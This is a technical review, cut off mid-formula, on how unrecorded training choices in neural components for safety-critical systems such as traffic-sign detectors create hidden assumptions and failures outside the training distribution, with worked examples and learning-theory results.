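# Hidden assumptions in the training of neural components for safety-critical systems, and failures outside the training distribution

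## What training choices assume, and when an input is out of distribution

A learning-enabled component is a part of an engineered system, and the component's behaviour comes from data instead of rules written by an engineer. Such components include pedestrian detectors in cars, learned controllers in aircraft and robots, and programs that read scans inside medical devices. Most are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable values (weights). A training procedure sets the weights so that the outputs match a collection of examples.

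If a fault in the component can injure someone, its makers have to argue that the whole system is safe enough for a stated use. They usually do this in an assurance case, which documents the argument and its evidence. The argument holds only under certain conditions. Some are written in the requirements, where a reviewer can find them. Developers introduced others during training, without writing them down, when they chose how to split the data, how large an image the network takes or which mistakes to penalise. A component can pass every test its makers set and still depend on these unwritten conditions, so it may fail when one of them stops holding on a real road or in a real hospital.

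### A traffic-sign detector and its training pipeline

A traffic-sign detector in a car, for example, receives frames from a camera behind the windscreen. It finds the signs in each frame, crops them out and assigns each one a class, such as "speed limit 50" or "no left turn". A planner then uses these classes to set the car's speed and path.

The training pipeline is the procedure that turns data into this component: collection, labelling, preprocessing, architecture, loss (the number that training minimises), optimisation, model selection and validation. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe a large pipeline for the classifying half of the job in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*. They gathered images from public datasets and the Internet, cut out the signs, merged the labels of many countries into 454 categories and added altered copies, which brought the total to 1,267,558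 samples. For their standard networks, they resized every crop to 224 × 224 pixels and started from weights already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In some networks, they kept training stable by switching off weight decay, which steadily pulls weights towards zero, for one type of layer. These are ordinary choices, but another team with the same brief, "read traffic signs", could have made each one differently and would have ended up with a different network.

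The difference matters because training images do not settle what the network should output for any other image. Countless functions agree on all the training images and disagree elsewhere. Whatever makes a learning procedure prefer one of them is its inductive bias. Part of the bias lies in the architecture. A convolutional network, the classic design for images, computes each layer from the one below by

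$$f_{i,j}^{(l)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{m,n} W_{m,n}^{(l)}\, f_{i+m,\,j+n}^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}\right)$$

where $f_{i,j}^{(l)}$ is the activation at position $(i,j)$ in layer $l$, the sum runs over a small neighbourhood, $W$ holds the weights, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is a fixed non-linear function. The weights carry no index for the position, so the same small pattern-matcher runs over the whole picture. A transformer, the main rival design, lets every patch of the image draw on every other patch from the start. Zhao and colleagues expect the convolutional preference for local patterns to suit centred signs and to handle wider context less well. They also grade whole families of networks by expected strength, and they label the grades as hypotheses from architecture and earlier literature, separate from their measurements. An engineer who picks a convolutional network "because signs are local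 patterns" has likewise made an assumption about signs, and picking the network does not test it.

More preferences come in through hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, weight decay and input resolution, which a team chooses before or around training instead of learning them from the data. *Towards a theory of out-of-distribution learning* (Geisa, Mehta and colleagues, 2021) writes a learner as a function with two inputs, $f(s_n, \lambda) = \hat{h}_n$, where $s_n$ is the set of $n$ training examples, $\lambda$ is the hyperparameter and $\hat{h}_n$ is the function that the learner produces. The hyperparameter can include prior knowledge, initial conditions and other side information. The paper omits $\lambda$ from most of its formulas for brevity, which is harmless in a theory paper but shows how easily hyperparameters can be overlooked.

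The random seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing only the seed produces a different network from the same pipeline. Researchers call a pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that have equal test scores but behave differently on other inputs.

Those test scores normally come from a held-out test. The team sets part of the data aside at random, keeps it out of training and measures accuracy on it. A high score shows how well the network handles further images from the same source. Anyone who reads it as a forecast for the road assumes, as Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022), in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, point out, that the training distribution and the distribution in use are identical. (The distribution of a source is, loosely, everything it can produce together with how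 often it produces each thing.)

### Assumptions on paper and off it

The best-known explicit assumption in automated driving is the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which the makers intend the system to work, such as road type, weather and speed. A reviewer can check an explicit assumption like this. An implicit assumption is a condition that the component's performance depends on but that does not appear in any requirement, test or document.

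Whether an assumption is stated or implicit depends on whose documents one reads. *Deep Learning for Large-Scale Traffic-Sign Detection and Recognition* (2019) introduced the DFG traffic-sign dataset, which began as survey photography for an inventory of road signs. The photographers could therefore work in the daytime and avoid bad weather, and the paper states that they did. If a supplier trains a detector on those images and writes nothing about daylight, daylight becomes an implicit assumption of the car. The held-out test won't reveal this assumption, because the held-out images were also taken in the daytime.

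Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, a survey of 104 papers on engineered systems that combine software with physical machinery, give the notion of an assumption an exact form. They work with four ingredients: a real system $w$, the environment $e$ it operates in, a model $m$ of the system, and the artefacts $x$ that exist before deployment, such as training data. An abstract guarantee $\hat{G}$ is a property of $m$ and $x$, which somebody can establish at a desk. An operational guarantee $G$ is a falsifiable claim about $w$ and $e$. An assumption $A$ is a condition on all four together, $u = (w, e, m, x)$, and it links the two guarantees:

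$$(m, x \models \hat{G}) \land (u \models A) \Rightarrow (w, e \models G)$$

A guarantee that holds for a model and its data also holds for a real system in its surroundings if the assumption holds for that combination of model, data, system and surroundings. For the detector, the guarantee might be that the network misreads at most 2 in 100 speed-limit signs in the held-out images. The corresponding claim about the road is that this car, on these roads, misreads at most 2 in 100. The second claim follows from the first if images from the road come from the same distribution as the dataset. Li and colleagues use this "no distribution shift" assumption as their example because it involves all four elements at once.

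The survey includes only assumptions that could turn out false. It leaves out statements such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably" because nothing would count as a violation. The arrow in the formula runs only from assumption to guarantee, so no conclusion follows when the assumption fails. The car may still read signs correctly, but the desk result no longer gives anyone a reason to expect it. Li and colleagues call an assumption a "necessary condition" for a guarantee. The proof does need the assumption, but whether the car needs it to read signs correctly on the road is an empirical question.

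Most learning theory assumes there is no distribution shift, an assumption that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) calls an "extremely brittle implicit contract". Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, report that developers of autonomous systems often make the same assumption, called the closed-world assumption. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes how training and test errors can both be satisfactory even though the data are necessarily incomplete and may under-represent the cases that matter for safety.

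### Eight common choices

"Same distribution" is a blanket condition. The individual choices in a pipeline make narrower ones, which an engineer can examine one at a time.

| Choice | What it assumes | An event that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of the images into training and test sets | A new image resembles the training images as closely as a test image does | The car passes signs that nobody photographed, after a test on near-copies of the training images |
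| Fixed list of classes | Every sign on the road is on the list | A road authority introduces a new sign |
| Normalisation constants from the training images | The camera in service delivers the same brightness and contrast | A supplier changes the sensor or its exposure software |
| Input resolution | The pixels that remain suffice to tell the classes apart | The car has to read a sign from further away |
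| Mirror-image augmentation | A mirrored sign keeps its meaning | The car meets a "no left turn" sign |
| Frame rate and history length | A sign stays in view for enough frames | The car drives faster, or the processor drops frames |
| Equal cost for all errors | Every confusion does the same harm | The network reads a 30 limit as 100 |
| Settings tuned on held-out data | The best held-out score marks the best network for the road | The team tries hundreds of settings and keeps a lucky one |

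A random split can put nearly identical images in both the training and test sets. *Efficient and Low-Footprint Object Classification using Spatial Contrast* (2023) reports that each training track in the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a widely used collection with 43 sign classes, holds 30 images of one physical sign, many of them nearly identical. If someone randomly assigned 75% of such images to training and 25% to test, the chance that none of the other 29 images in a given test image's track ended up in the training set would be 0.25 to the power of 29, which is effectively zero. The benchmark's creators took the tracks into account when they split it, but other datasets have been split less carefully. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2023) found that under one split of AOLP, a dataset of licence plates, that is common in the literature, 413 of the 611 test images (67.6%) had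 duplicates in the training set.

The DFG dataset keeps all images of one physical sign on the same side of the split. Zhao and colleagues keep each original image together with its altered copies, but this rule alone can still separate two photographs of the same signpost. Even a perfect grouping only tests new signs from the same cameras and places. To test beyond those conditions, Zhao and colleagues ran separate transfer tests, removing the whole target dataset from training and, if it came from a single region, every other training image from that region.

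Mirror-image augmentation, which enlarges the training set with flipped copies, assumes that a flipped image keeps its label. For turn signs this is false from the start, since a flipped "no left turn" is a "no right turn" with the wrong label. *CURE-TSR* (Temel, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) added copies flipped horizontally, vertically or both ways, and recognition performance fell by 6.78%, which the paper attributes mainly to the asymmetry of signs. The experiment included upside-down copies and used fairly simple classifiers, so the figure is weak evidence of what horizontal flips alone would do to a modern network. *CeyMo* (2021), a dataset of road markings, avoids the labelling problem by using flipped right arrows as additional examples of the scarcer left arrows. It does not flip images with bus-lane, cycle-lane or "slow" markings, which lose their meaning when mirrored.

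The last layer determines the list of classes, and the loss determines the penalty for errors. A standard classifier ends in a softmax, which converts its raw scores into probabilities that add up to one over the classes in the training data. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) points out that an input belonging to none of the classes is therefore still assigned one of them, even if the network has learned its training distribution perfectly. A network with the 43 outputs of the German benchmark cannot report most of the 454 categories in the newer dataset. The usual loss, cross-entropy, equals $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class $y$. For a sign that shows 30, the penalty is therefore the same whether the rest of the probability is on 40 or on 100. The paper adds that this loss treats every training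 image as unambiguous and deserving of full confidence. That assumption is doubtful for a muddy sign at dusk.

Engineers tend to treat resolution and normalisation as routine preprocessing. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) criticises the German benchmark because its signs fill most of the picture, while a sign in an ordinary road image usually takes up less than 1% of it. In a frame of 1360 × 1024 pixels, a square sign covering 1% of the area has sides of about 118 pixels. If the whole frame is shrunk to a width of 224 pixels, those sides shrink to about 19 pixels, and Zhao and colleagues class a crop below 30 pixels as low in clarity. Enlarging a tiny crop to 224 × 224 pixels does not recover the missing digits.

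Normalisation typically subtracts a mean brightness from each pixel and divides the result by a measure of spread. If the training images have a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 60, a new camera that delivers half the brightness moves the normalised mean from 0 to −1 and halves the spread, so every later layer receives values outside its usual range. Preprocessing can also remove a model's dependence on brightness or colour. When Temel and colleagues artificially darkened their test images, accuracy fell by a few percent at most, which they attribute to normalisation. Severe loss of colour reduced accuracy by at least 10% for classifiers that used colour, but barely changed it for those that used only brightness.

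Tuning can inflate a network's measured accuracy. Suppose a team tries 200 settings, each producing a network with a true accuracy of 95%, and scores each network on 1,000 held-out images. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, so if the networks' errors were independent, the best score would be near 97%. Real networks share many of their errors, so the inflation is usually smaller. The larger problem is that tuning favors settings that score well on the held-out images, even when the network does so by relying on a quirk those images share with the training images.

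### Out of which distribution?

The literature sorts the table's events by which part of the distribution changes. Write $x$ for the image and $y$ for its correct label. Hodge and colleagues define a covariate shift as a change in $p(x)$, the mix of inputs, while $p(y|x)$, the labelling of any given input, stays constant. A detector trained on daytime images and then used at night faces a covariate shift. In a label shift, $p(y)$ changes while $p(x|y)$ does not. This happens when a car leaves the city for a motorway full of roadworks, where temporary limits go from one sign in a hundred to one in five but look the same as before. (Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with an entirely new class.) Developers sometimes create a label shift on purpose. In *Efficient and Low-Footprint Object Classification using Spatial Contrast*, the training set holds 400 images of every class, while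 the test set keeps the classes at their natural frequencies. In a concept shift, $p(x)$ stays the same and $p(y|x)$ changes. For example, if the authority extends an existing sign against overtaking by lorries to cover cars with trailers, the same picture needs a different label.

All three compare one distribution with another, so they don't cover a network that fails on ordinary images, which is at least as important to a safety engineer. Hodge and colleagues include this case in a diagram of nested regions, with a traffic-sign detector as their example. The region $W$ contains everything the system could meet, and the ODD is a region $C$ inside it. The trained model covers only part of $C$, a region $M$ that has holes, $B$. A Chinese sign in front of a car for the European market lies outside the ODD. A rare European sign with only a handful of training images lies inside the ODD, in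 the part that the data missed. The holes $B$ have a different cause. The team set its hyperparameters for the highest overall score, and the resulting network never learned a particular sign although the data contained it.

There is no sharp line between a gap in the data and a gap in the learning, since either more images or better training settings may fix errors on a rare sign. One workable way to tell them apart is to retrain on the same data with other training choices and see whether the gap closes. Such a gap can survive model selection because it barely changes overall accuracy. The test set of Zhao and colleagues has 233,611 images, but some categories have fewer than 40. A network that misread all 39 test images of one category would lose less than 0.02 percentage points of accuracy.

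The images in a learning gap are ordinary images from the training distribution that the network gets wrong. Hodge and colleagues still count them as out of distribution "with respect to" the model, while Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call such cases in-distribution errors. The two groups describe the same failure but measure it against different references, so the phrase "out of distribution" has no definite meaning until a writer names the reference.

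The term "out of distribution" is widely used, but its definition varies across the literature. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025), an input is out of distribution if it comes from any distribution not identical to the component's training distribution. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for methods that detect such inputs, instead uses the term for inputs with a vanishingly small probability density under a reference distribution. Frames from a slightly rainier autumn would meet the first definition but not the second if each one resembled frames in the training set. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, leaves the meaning of "distribution" to the application and notes that most work focuses on new classes, though some also covers covariate shift. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution'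 Is and Is Not*, criticise the plain difference-in-distribution definition and separate four meanings of the term. They worry that people may believe they have made progress on out-of-distribution data in general when the progress holds only for a limited case.

The data don't provide a clear threshold for when an input is out of distribution either. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, in steps and recorded one network's accuracy at each step. It fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. Accuracy dropped at the first step, but most answers were still right, so these figures don't show at which step the images left the distribution. Citing earlier work on the geometry of image data, Guérin and colleagues conclude that only the training images themselves are unambiguously in distribution.

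They propose to ask about errors instead. If $f$ is the network and $\Omega(x)$ the true answer for input $x$, the scope of the network is

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x \in \mathcal{X} \mid f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

that is, the set of inputs it gets right. A run-time monitor, a mechanism that watches a component in operation and signals when its output should not be trusted, ought on this view to flag inputs outside the scope, however ordinary or strange they look. For safety that is the better target. It has a cost that the formula hides: on the road nobody has $\Omega(x)$, so a monitor has to estimate the scope from the training data, and the old question of what resembles the training data comes back in. "Out of distribution" also remains useful when it comes with its reference attached, as in "out of distribution relative to the daytime images of DFG". An engineer can check a statement like that.

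### From a broken assumption to a hazard

A broken assumption can lead to failure in three ways. In the most familiar, an assumption that was once true becomes false because the environment changes or the system moves to a new one. Tan and colleagues give the example of a car trained on Swedish data and then used in Australia, where it meets jumping kangaroos. Hodge and colleagues add faults inside the machine, such as a camera that starts to blur or a mounting that works loose.

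Alternatively, the model has a gap from the start and can fail even if nothing changes. The mirrored turn signs are one example. Shortcuts are another: they are cues that predict the label in the training data but not under the conditions of use. If most pictures of one sign came from a single camera with a greenish tint, the tint would predict the label, and a network that used it would score well on the held-out test. Such a failure appears only when the right input arrives, which may be on the first day or after three years.

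A system's own actions can also lead to inputs outside the training distribution. A car operates in a closed loop, so the component's outputs change the world and therefore its next inputs. Suppose the detector confirms a sign only after ten frames that agree, the camera delivers ten frames a second, and a sign becomes legible at 20 metres. The car gets 14 frames before it passes the sign at 50 km/h, but only 6 at 120 km/h. If the detector misses a 50 km/h limit and the car continues at 120, it can't confirm the next sign either, so the first error leads to a second. Recordings of drivers who obeyed the first limit don't include approaches to the next sign at 120 km/h. Hodge and colleagues make a related point about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. In that setting, being out of distribution is a matter of how the system interacts with its environment,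 and a whole sequence of inputs may matter.

A claim that a training choice endangered someone has five links: someone made a choice, the choice relied on an assumption, the assumption failed in use, that failure caused the component to give a wrong output, and the output created a hazard, meaning a state of the system from which harm can follow. In the detector example, the team turned on mirror-image augmentation, which assumes that mirrored signs keep their meaning. When the car reached a junction with a "no left turn" sign, the network output "no right turn", and the planner turned the car left into oncoming traffic.

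Any of these links can fail while the others hold. The brightened photographs violate an assumption, but the outputs are still mostly correct, at least at first. A wrong output may cause no harm because the next frame corrects it, a map contradicts it or a driver brakes. Showing that a training choice caused a wrong output requires changing that choice, keeping the rest of the pipeline fixed and comparing the results, ideally on a stress test, which checks a required behaviour that the held-out test does not.

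Tan and colleagues make a similar distinction. They call risks that arise directly from design and development choices first-order, and the harm that follows when the system interacts with the real world second-order. They use the International Organization for Standardization's definition of risk, which combines the consequence of an event with its likelihood. Held-out accuracy measures neither for a car in traffic, because it weights each error by how often the sign appeared in the dataset and counts a misread parking sign the same as a misread stop sign.

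## Mathematical results: what decides a network's output where it has no data

Outside the training distribution, a network's output depends on the inductive bias of its pipeline. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, calls generalising to a different distribution "unsolvable without assumptions on the task at hand". For very simple networks, one can derive by hand which assumption each training choice introduces, but the mathematical results are less complete for the networks used in cars and scanners.

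### No free lunch

The most general result is the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. It shows that all learning algorithms have the same error on inputs outside the training set when that error is averaged over every possible assignment of true labels.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. After a learner has tried six kinds, four labellings of the other two are consistent with what it has tasted. Whatever it predicts, it gets both right under one labelling, one right under two, and neither right under the last. Its average error on the untried kinds is therefore one half, as it is for a learner that always predicts the opposite. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's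 Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a version of the theorem for $k$ classes, where the average error is $(k-1)/k$. For the 43 classes of the German traffic sign benchmark, that is 97.7%, the same as random guessing.

The obvious objection is that nobody lives in such a world. Weighting all labellings equally means that training data carry no information about unseen inputs, so of course no algorithm can learn. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that he never offered the uniform average as a description of reality. He uses it as a tool, and he points out that "the world is not uniform" does not favour any particular algorithm. If one averages over all possible distributions of problems instead of over all problems, the algorithms tie again. Anyone who prefers one algorithm therefore has to say in which way the world is not uniform, and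 that is an assumption about the world. His formula for the error $c$ outside a training set $d$ keeps the two sides apart. With finitely many possible functions, it amounts to

$$\Pr(\text{error} = c) = \sum_{h}\sum_{f} A_d(h)\; W_d(f)\; M_d(h, f, c)$$

Here $A_d(h)$ is the chance that the algorithm returns the function $h$ after training on $d$, $W_d(f)$ is the chance that $f$ is the true function given the data, and $M_d$ picks out the pairs of $h$ and $f$ that produce the error $c$. Since $A_d$ describes only the algorithm and $W_d$ describes only the world, performance depends on how well the two match.

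Wolpert applies this to held-out testing. One scientist picks whichever candidate model scores best on held-out data, and another picks whichever scores worst. Averaged over all possible targets, the two scientists do equally well. Wolpert doubts that any scientist would pick the worst scorer, but he notes that nobody has managed to write down the assumption that rules out doing so.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this concedes too much to Wolpert. Moving up a level only applies the uniform average at that level, and they argue that he needs to justify averaging uniformly at all. They keep a weaker statement that needs no average, which is that any algorithm whose only input is data does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. They add that many standard algorithms also take as input a model that expresses what the user is willing to assume, and that theory can justify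 the algorithm relative to that model. This defence of learning theory is reasonable, but it helps an assurance case only if somebody has written the model down, and in a training pipeline much of the model is in default settings.

### Is the world simple?

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) say in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real datasets differ from uniformly random data in having low Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs them. Random data almost never compress, since at most one string of bits in 512 has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself. Goldblum and colleagues argue that neural networks favour compressible answers too. They turned tables about advertising clicks and airline delays into images, and convolutional networks designed for photographs still predicted the labels well. GPT-3, a language model, gave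 number sequences exponentially lower probability as their complexity rose. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights produced repetitive sequences more often than chance would.

Their explanation for why this works rests on a standard bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(h) - \hat{R}(h) \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{K_p(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $R(h)$ is the true error of the function $h$, $\hat{R}(h)$ is its error on $n$ training examples and $K_p(h)$ is the length of its shortest program in bits. If a network compresses to 10,000 bits and its makers trained it on a million images, its true error is at most 5.9 percentage points above its training error, with 99% probability. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems "should play no part" in deciding which inductive biases to build in.

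The bound holds only for new examples from the training distribution. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish learning problems on which a learner fails from unusual test inputs on which a trained model fails, and their argument concerns the learning problems.

What simplicity explains is also disputed. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) examines the many recent accounts that credit the success of deep learning to a preference for simple functions. In classical theory, a theorem links the simplicity of a whole class of functions to good generalisation. The newer accounts use "simplicity" for properties of a single function, such as small weights or a short description, without a theorem that connects these properties to generalisation. The bound above is not a clear counterexample, even though it applies to a single $h$, because $K_p$ appears in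 it only as a result of Goldblum and colleagues' choice of a prior that favours short programs. A prior favouring a different set of functions would give an equally valid bound for those functions. The simplicity of the world is therefore still an assumption, which is well supported for ordinary data but has no particular support for data from a sensor that has just failed.

### Two sensors that always agreed

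A small example makes the role of each choice visible. Suppose a driver-assistance system estimates the closing speed, the speed at which the car approaches the vehicle ahead, from two sensors with readings $x_1$ and $x_2$:

$$\hat{v} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

In every training record, both sensors report the true speed $v$. The estimate is then $(w_1 + w_2)v$, so every pair of weights that sums to 1 fits the data perfectly.

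Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With squared error, the gradient for one record is

$$\nabla = 2v^2 (w_1 + w_2 - 1)\,(1, 1)$$

Its two components are equal, so each step changes both weights by the same amount. Starting from (0, 0), the weights rise together until they reach (0.5, 0.5). If they start at (0.8, −0.2), their sum is 0.6, so each gains 0.2 and training ends at (1, 0). A different random seed could produce this difference.

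Now the second sensor fails and reads 0 while the true closing speed is 10 m/s. The (0.5, 0.5) model estimates 5 m/s and the (1, 0) model estimates 10 m/s. If the vehicle ahead is 20 metres away, the driver has two seconds before a collision, but the (0.5, 0.5) model calculates four.

Preprocessing matters as much as the starting point. If someone multiplies the second input by 3 before training, a perfect fit requires $w_1 + 3w_2 = 1$, and the gradient points along (1, 3). Starting from zero, gradient descent converges to the weights (0.1, 0.3). When the second sensor fails, the estimate is 1 m/s, so there appear to be 20 seconds left.

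The optimiser and the architecture also affect the final weights. Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent, divides the step for each weight by a running measure of that weight's gradients. This cancels the factor of 3 in the gradient, so both weights again move equally and end at (0.25, 0.25). To change the architecture, a designer can leave the inputs unscaled and replace each weight with the square of a trainable number, a crude way of stacking two layers. Gradient descent then multiplies both weights by the same factor instead of adding the same amount to each. Weights that start at 0.02 and 0.01 finish near 0.67 and 0.33.

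| Training choice | Final weights | Estimate if sensor 2 reads 0 | Estimate if sensor 1 reads 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 5 m/s | 5 m/s |
| Start at (0.8, −0.2) | (1, 0) | 10 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Second input × 3, start at (0, 0) | (0.1, 0.3) | 1 m/s | 9 m/s |
| Second input × 3, Adam, start at (0, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) | 2.5 m/s | 7.5 m/s |
| Squared weights, start at (0.02, 0.01) | (0.67, 0.33) | 6.7 m/s | 3.3 m/s |

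The true speed is 10 m/s in every case. The model that works perfectly with a dead second sensor is useless with a dead first sensor, so choosing the best model requires an assumption about which sensor will fail.

No held-out test can separate these models. With the inputs in their original units, the estimate can be rewritten as

$$\hat{v} = (w_1 + w_2)\,\frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + (w_1 - w_2)\,\frac{x_1 - x_2}{2}$$

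Training fixes $w_1 + w_2$. The difference $w_1 - w_2$ multiplies only the disagreement between the sensors, which is zero in every training record and every held-out record from the same source. Every model would therefore still score perfectly on a million more test records from that source.

Real sensors never agree exactly, but a little noise may make the problem worse. Suppose each reading has an independent error of about 0.1 m/s. The (0.5, 0.5) model then has a typical held-out error of 0.07 m/s, because averaging cancels some of the noise, while the (1, 0) model has 0.10 m/s. The (0.5, 0.5) model therefore scores better on the held-out test, even though it halves the closing speed when the second sensor fails.

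### What the training settings do to the two sensors

In the noise-free example, the learning rate affects how fast the weights converge but not their final values, unless it is so large that training diverges. The batch size, the number of records used in each step, does not affect the final values either, because every record moves the weights along the same line.

Weight decay changes the weights that training ends with. It shrinks both weights, but the data constrain only their sum, so the difference between them slowly disappears. Given enough steps, the result no longer depends on the starting weights. If each step shrinks the weights by 0.01%, a run that reached (1, 0) will drift to about (0.75, 0.25) after 6,900 more steps, and its estimate with a dead second sensor will drop from 10 to 7.5 m/s.

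Early stopping, which ends training when the held-out error stops improving, preserves that accidental dependence on the starting weights. With the small noise above and typical speeds of 10 m/s, training corrects the sum of the weights 20,000 times faster than their difference. A run that starts at (0.8, −0.2) quickly gets close to (1, 0) and would then need 20,000 times as long to drift towards (0.5, 0.5). The held-out error hardly changes during that drift, so a team watching it may well stop near (1, 0).

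All of this follows from the rule that plain gradient descent, on a linear model with squared error, ends at the perfect fit nearest to its starting weights. Which fit is nearest depends on the units of the inputs, which is why a factor of 3 had such an effect. Theorists can extend the rule to very wide networks whose weights barely move during training (lazy training). Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, cautions that such a theorem may explain why a wide network converges without explaining how it learns features, the internal detectors for edges and shapes that deep networks build. Squaring the weights adds only one multiplication, but that is enough to break the rule. The sensor example therefore shows that unrecorded choices can decide a working sign detector's output, but we can't use it to predict how they will decide it.

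### The preference for simple functions

No such formula exists for deep networks in general. Researchers have, however, repeatedly observed a simplicity bias, meaning that networks fit their data with simple functions even when more complex and possibly more robust ones fit equally well. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) collects examples. Two-layer networks tend to depend on only a few combinations of their inputs, and transformers typically learn the effects of single inputs and small groups of inputs before they learn larger interactions. The paper describes the bias as not yet fully explained.

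Simplicity needs a measure. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, draw straight lines between pairs of training examples and add up how much the network's output rises and falls along the way:

$$TV(f, \mathcal{T}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_1, x_2 \sim \mathcal{T}} \int_{x_1}^{x_2} |f'(x)|\, dx$$

A function that changes gradually from one value to another scores lower than one that wiggles. They found that this score closely tracks a frequency-based measure, which splits the function into slow and fast waves, so in practice "simple" and "low-frequency" mean much the same thing. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) also proposes a frequency-based measure, because earlier ones worked only on carefully controlled datasets.

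Recent evidence suggests that the bias towards simple functions comes from the network's architecture. Many researchers had long credited it to stochastic gradient descent, which trains on small random batches. Teney and colleagues cite experiments in which networks with random weights already favoured simple functions, and earlier work that traced much of the effect to the ReLU, the standard activation function, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Goldblum and colleagues also point out that networks generalise well when every training step uses the full dataset, and even when training uses no gradients at all. If they are right, batch size influences this bias less than the choice of activation function, which many teams never revisit.

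Whether the bias helps depends on the task. Teney and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a curve defined by about 50 adjustable points. An outer loop tuned the curve for accuracy on validation data, and an inner loop trained fresh networks with each version. On four standard sets of small images, the tuned curves performed barely better than the ReLU, and some were almost identical to GELU, a widely used smooth variant. When networks had to predict the digit in the same images as a number instead of a class, the tuned curves performed clearly better because they let the network represent more complex functions. On 16 tabular datasets, plain ReLU networks generally performed worse than decision trees, but networks with tuned curves matched the trees.

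The closing-speed estimator is a regression on a few readings, so it looks more like the cases where the standard bias fits badly. But the evidence comes from small networks, with three layers for the images and up to four hidden layers for the tabular data. It is unclear how much of it carries over to a large detector.

A bias toward simple rules can also favor shortcuts. In the earlier example of a camera with a greenish tint, "greenish means 80" is a simpler rule than any rule about the shapes of digits. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as writing the shortest message that describes a rule and then corrects the labels it gets wrong. For illustration, suppose the tint rule takes 100 bits to describe and matches 95% of the labels in a two-class problem, while the digit rule takes 2,000 bits and matches all of them. Correcting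 the tint rule's errors takes about 0.29 bits per training image, so the tint rule gives the shorter message below roughly 6,600 images, and the digit rule does above that.

On this account, more data can stop a network from relying on a shortcut if the data include exceptions to it. If the tint matched every label, no amount of data would help. Marty and colleagues also identify the opposite case, in which more data make a complicated but unreliable cue worth its added complexity, so a smaller dataset would have given a more robust network. They tested these predictions on a semi-synthetic benchmark, and the networks switched features in the predicted order.

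### Wide margins and a false cue

A classifier can learn a shortcut even when the shortcut is no simpler than the genuine evidence and that evidence is complete. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows this with tasks in which a linear rule on the genuine features determines the label perfectly, while the false cue is only partly reliable. Linear classifiers trained on these tasks still used the false cue.

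The explanation starts from a theorem that Soudry and colleagues, and Ji and Telgarsky, published in 2018. It concerns a linear classifier trained with the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, on data that a straight boundary can separate. The loss on an example shrinks as its score grows but never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing. The examples closest to the boundary soon account for nearly all of each update. The direction of the weights therefore approaches that of the maximum-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from the closest examples. The smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side define the same boundary. Unlike in the sensor example, the starting weights don't affect the final direction.

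A wide margin can favour the false cue. Suppose a classifier uses the score $ax + bc$ to separate signs reading 80 (positive score) from signs reading 30 (negative score), where $x$ measures how clearly the digits look like an 80 or a 30, and $c$ is +1 for a greenish image and −1 otherwise. In the training set, most of the 80 signs are greenish and most of the 30 signs are not. Some of the signs that fit this pattern are muddy, with $x = \pm 0.2$, while the few exceptions happen to be all clean, with $x = \pm 1$.

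A classifier that uses only the digits needs $a = 5$ because of the muddy signs. If it also uses the tint, it must satisfy $0.2a + b \geq 1$ for the muddy majority and $a - b \geq 1$ for the clean minority. The smallest solution, and therefore the maximum-margin one, is $a = 5/3$ and $b = 2/3$, a weight vector of length 1.8 instead of 5. It classifies every training image correctly. But when the greenish camera photographs a muddy 30 sign, the score is $-1/3 + 2/3 = +1/3$, and the classifier reads 80.

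Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew. Let $\rho$ be the length of the weights needed to classify the minority from genuine features alone, divided by the length needed for the whole dataset. For a cue with values of ±1, they prove that the weight on the cue satisfies

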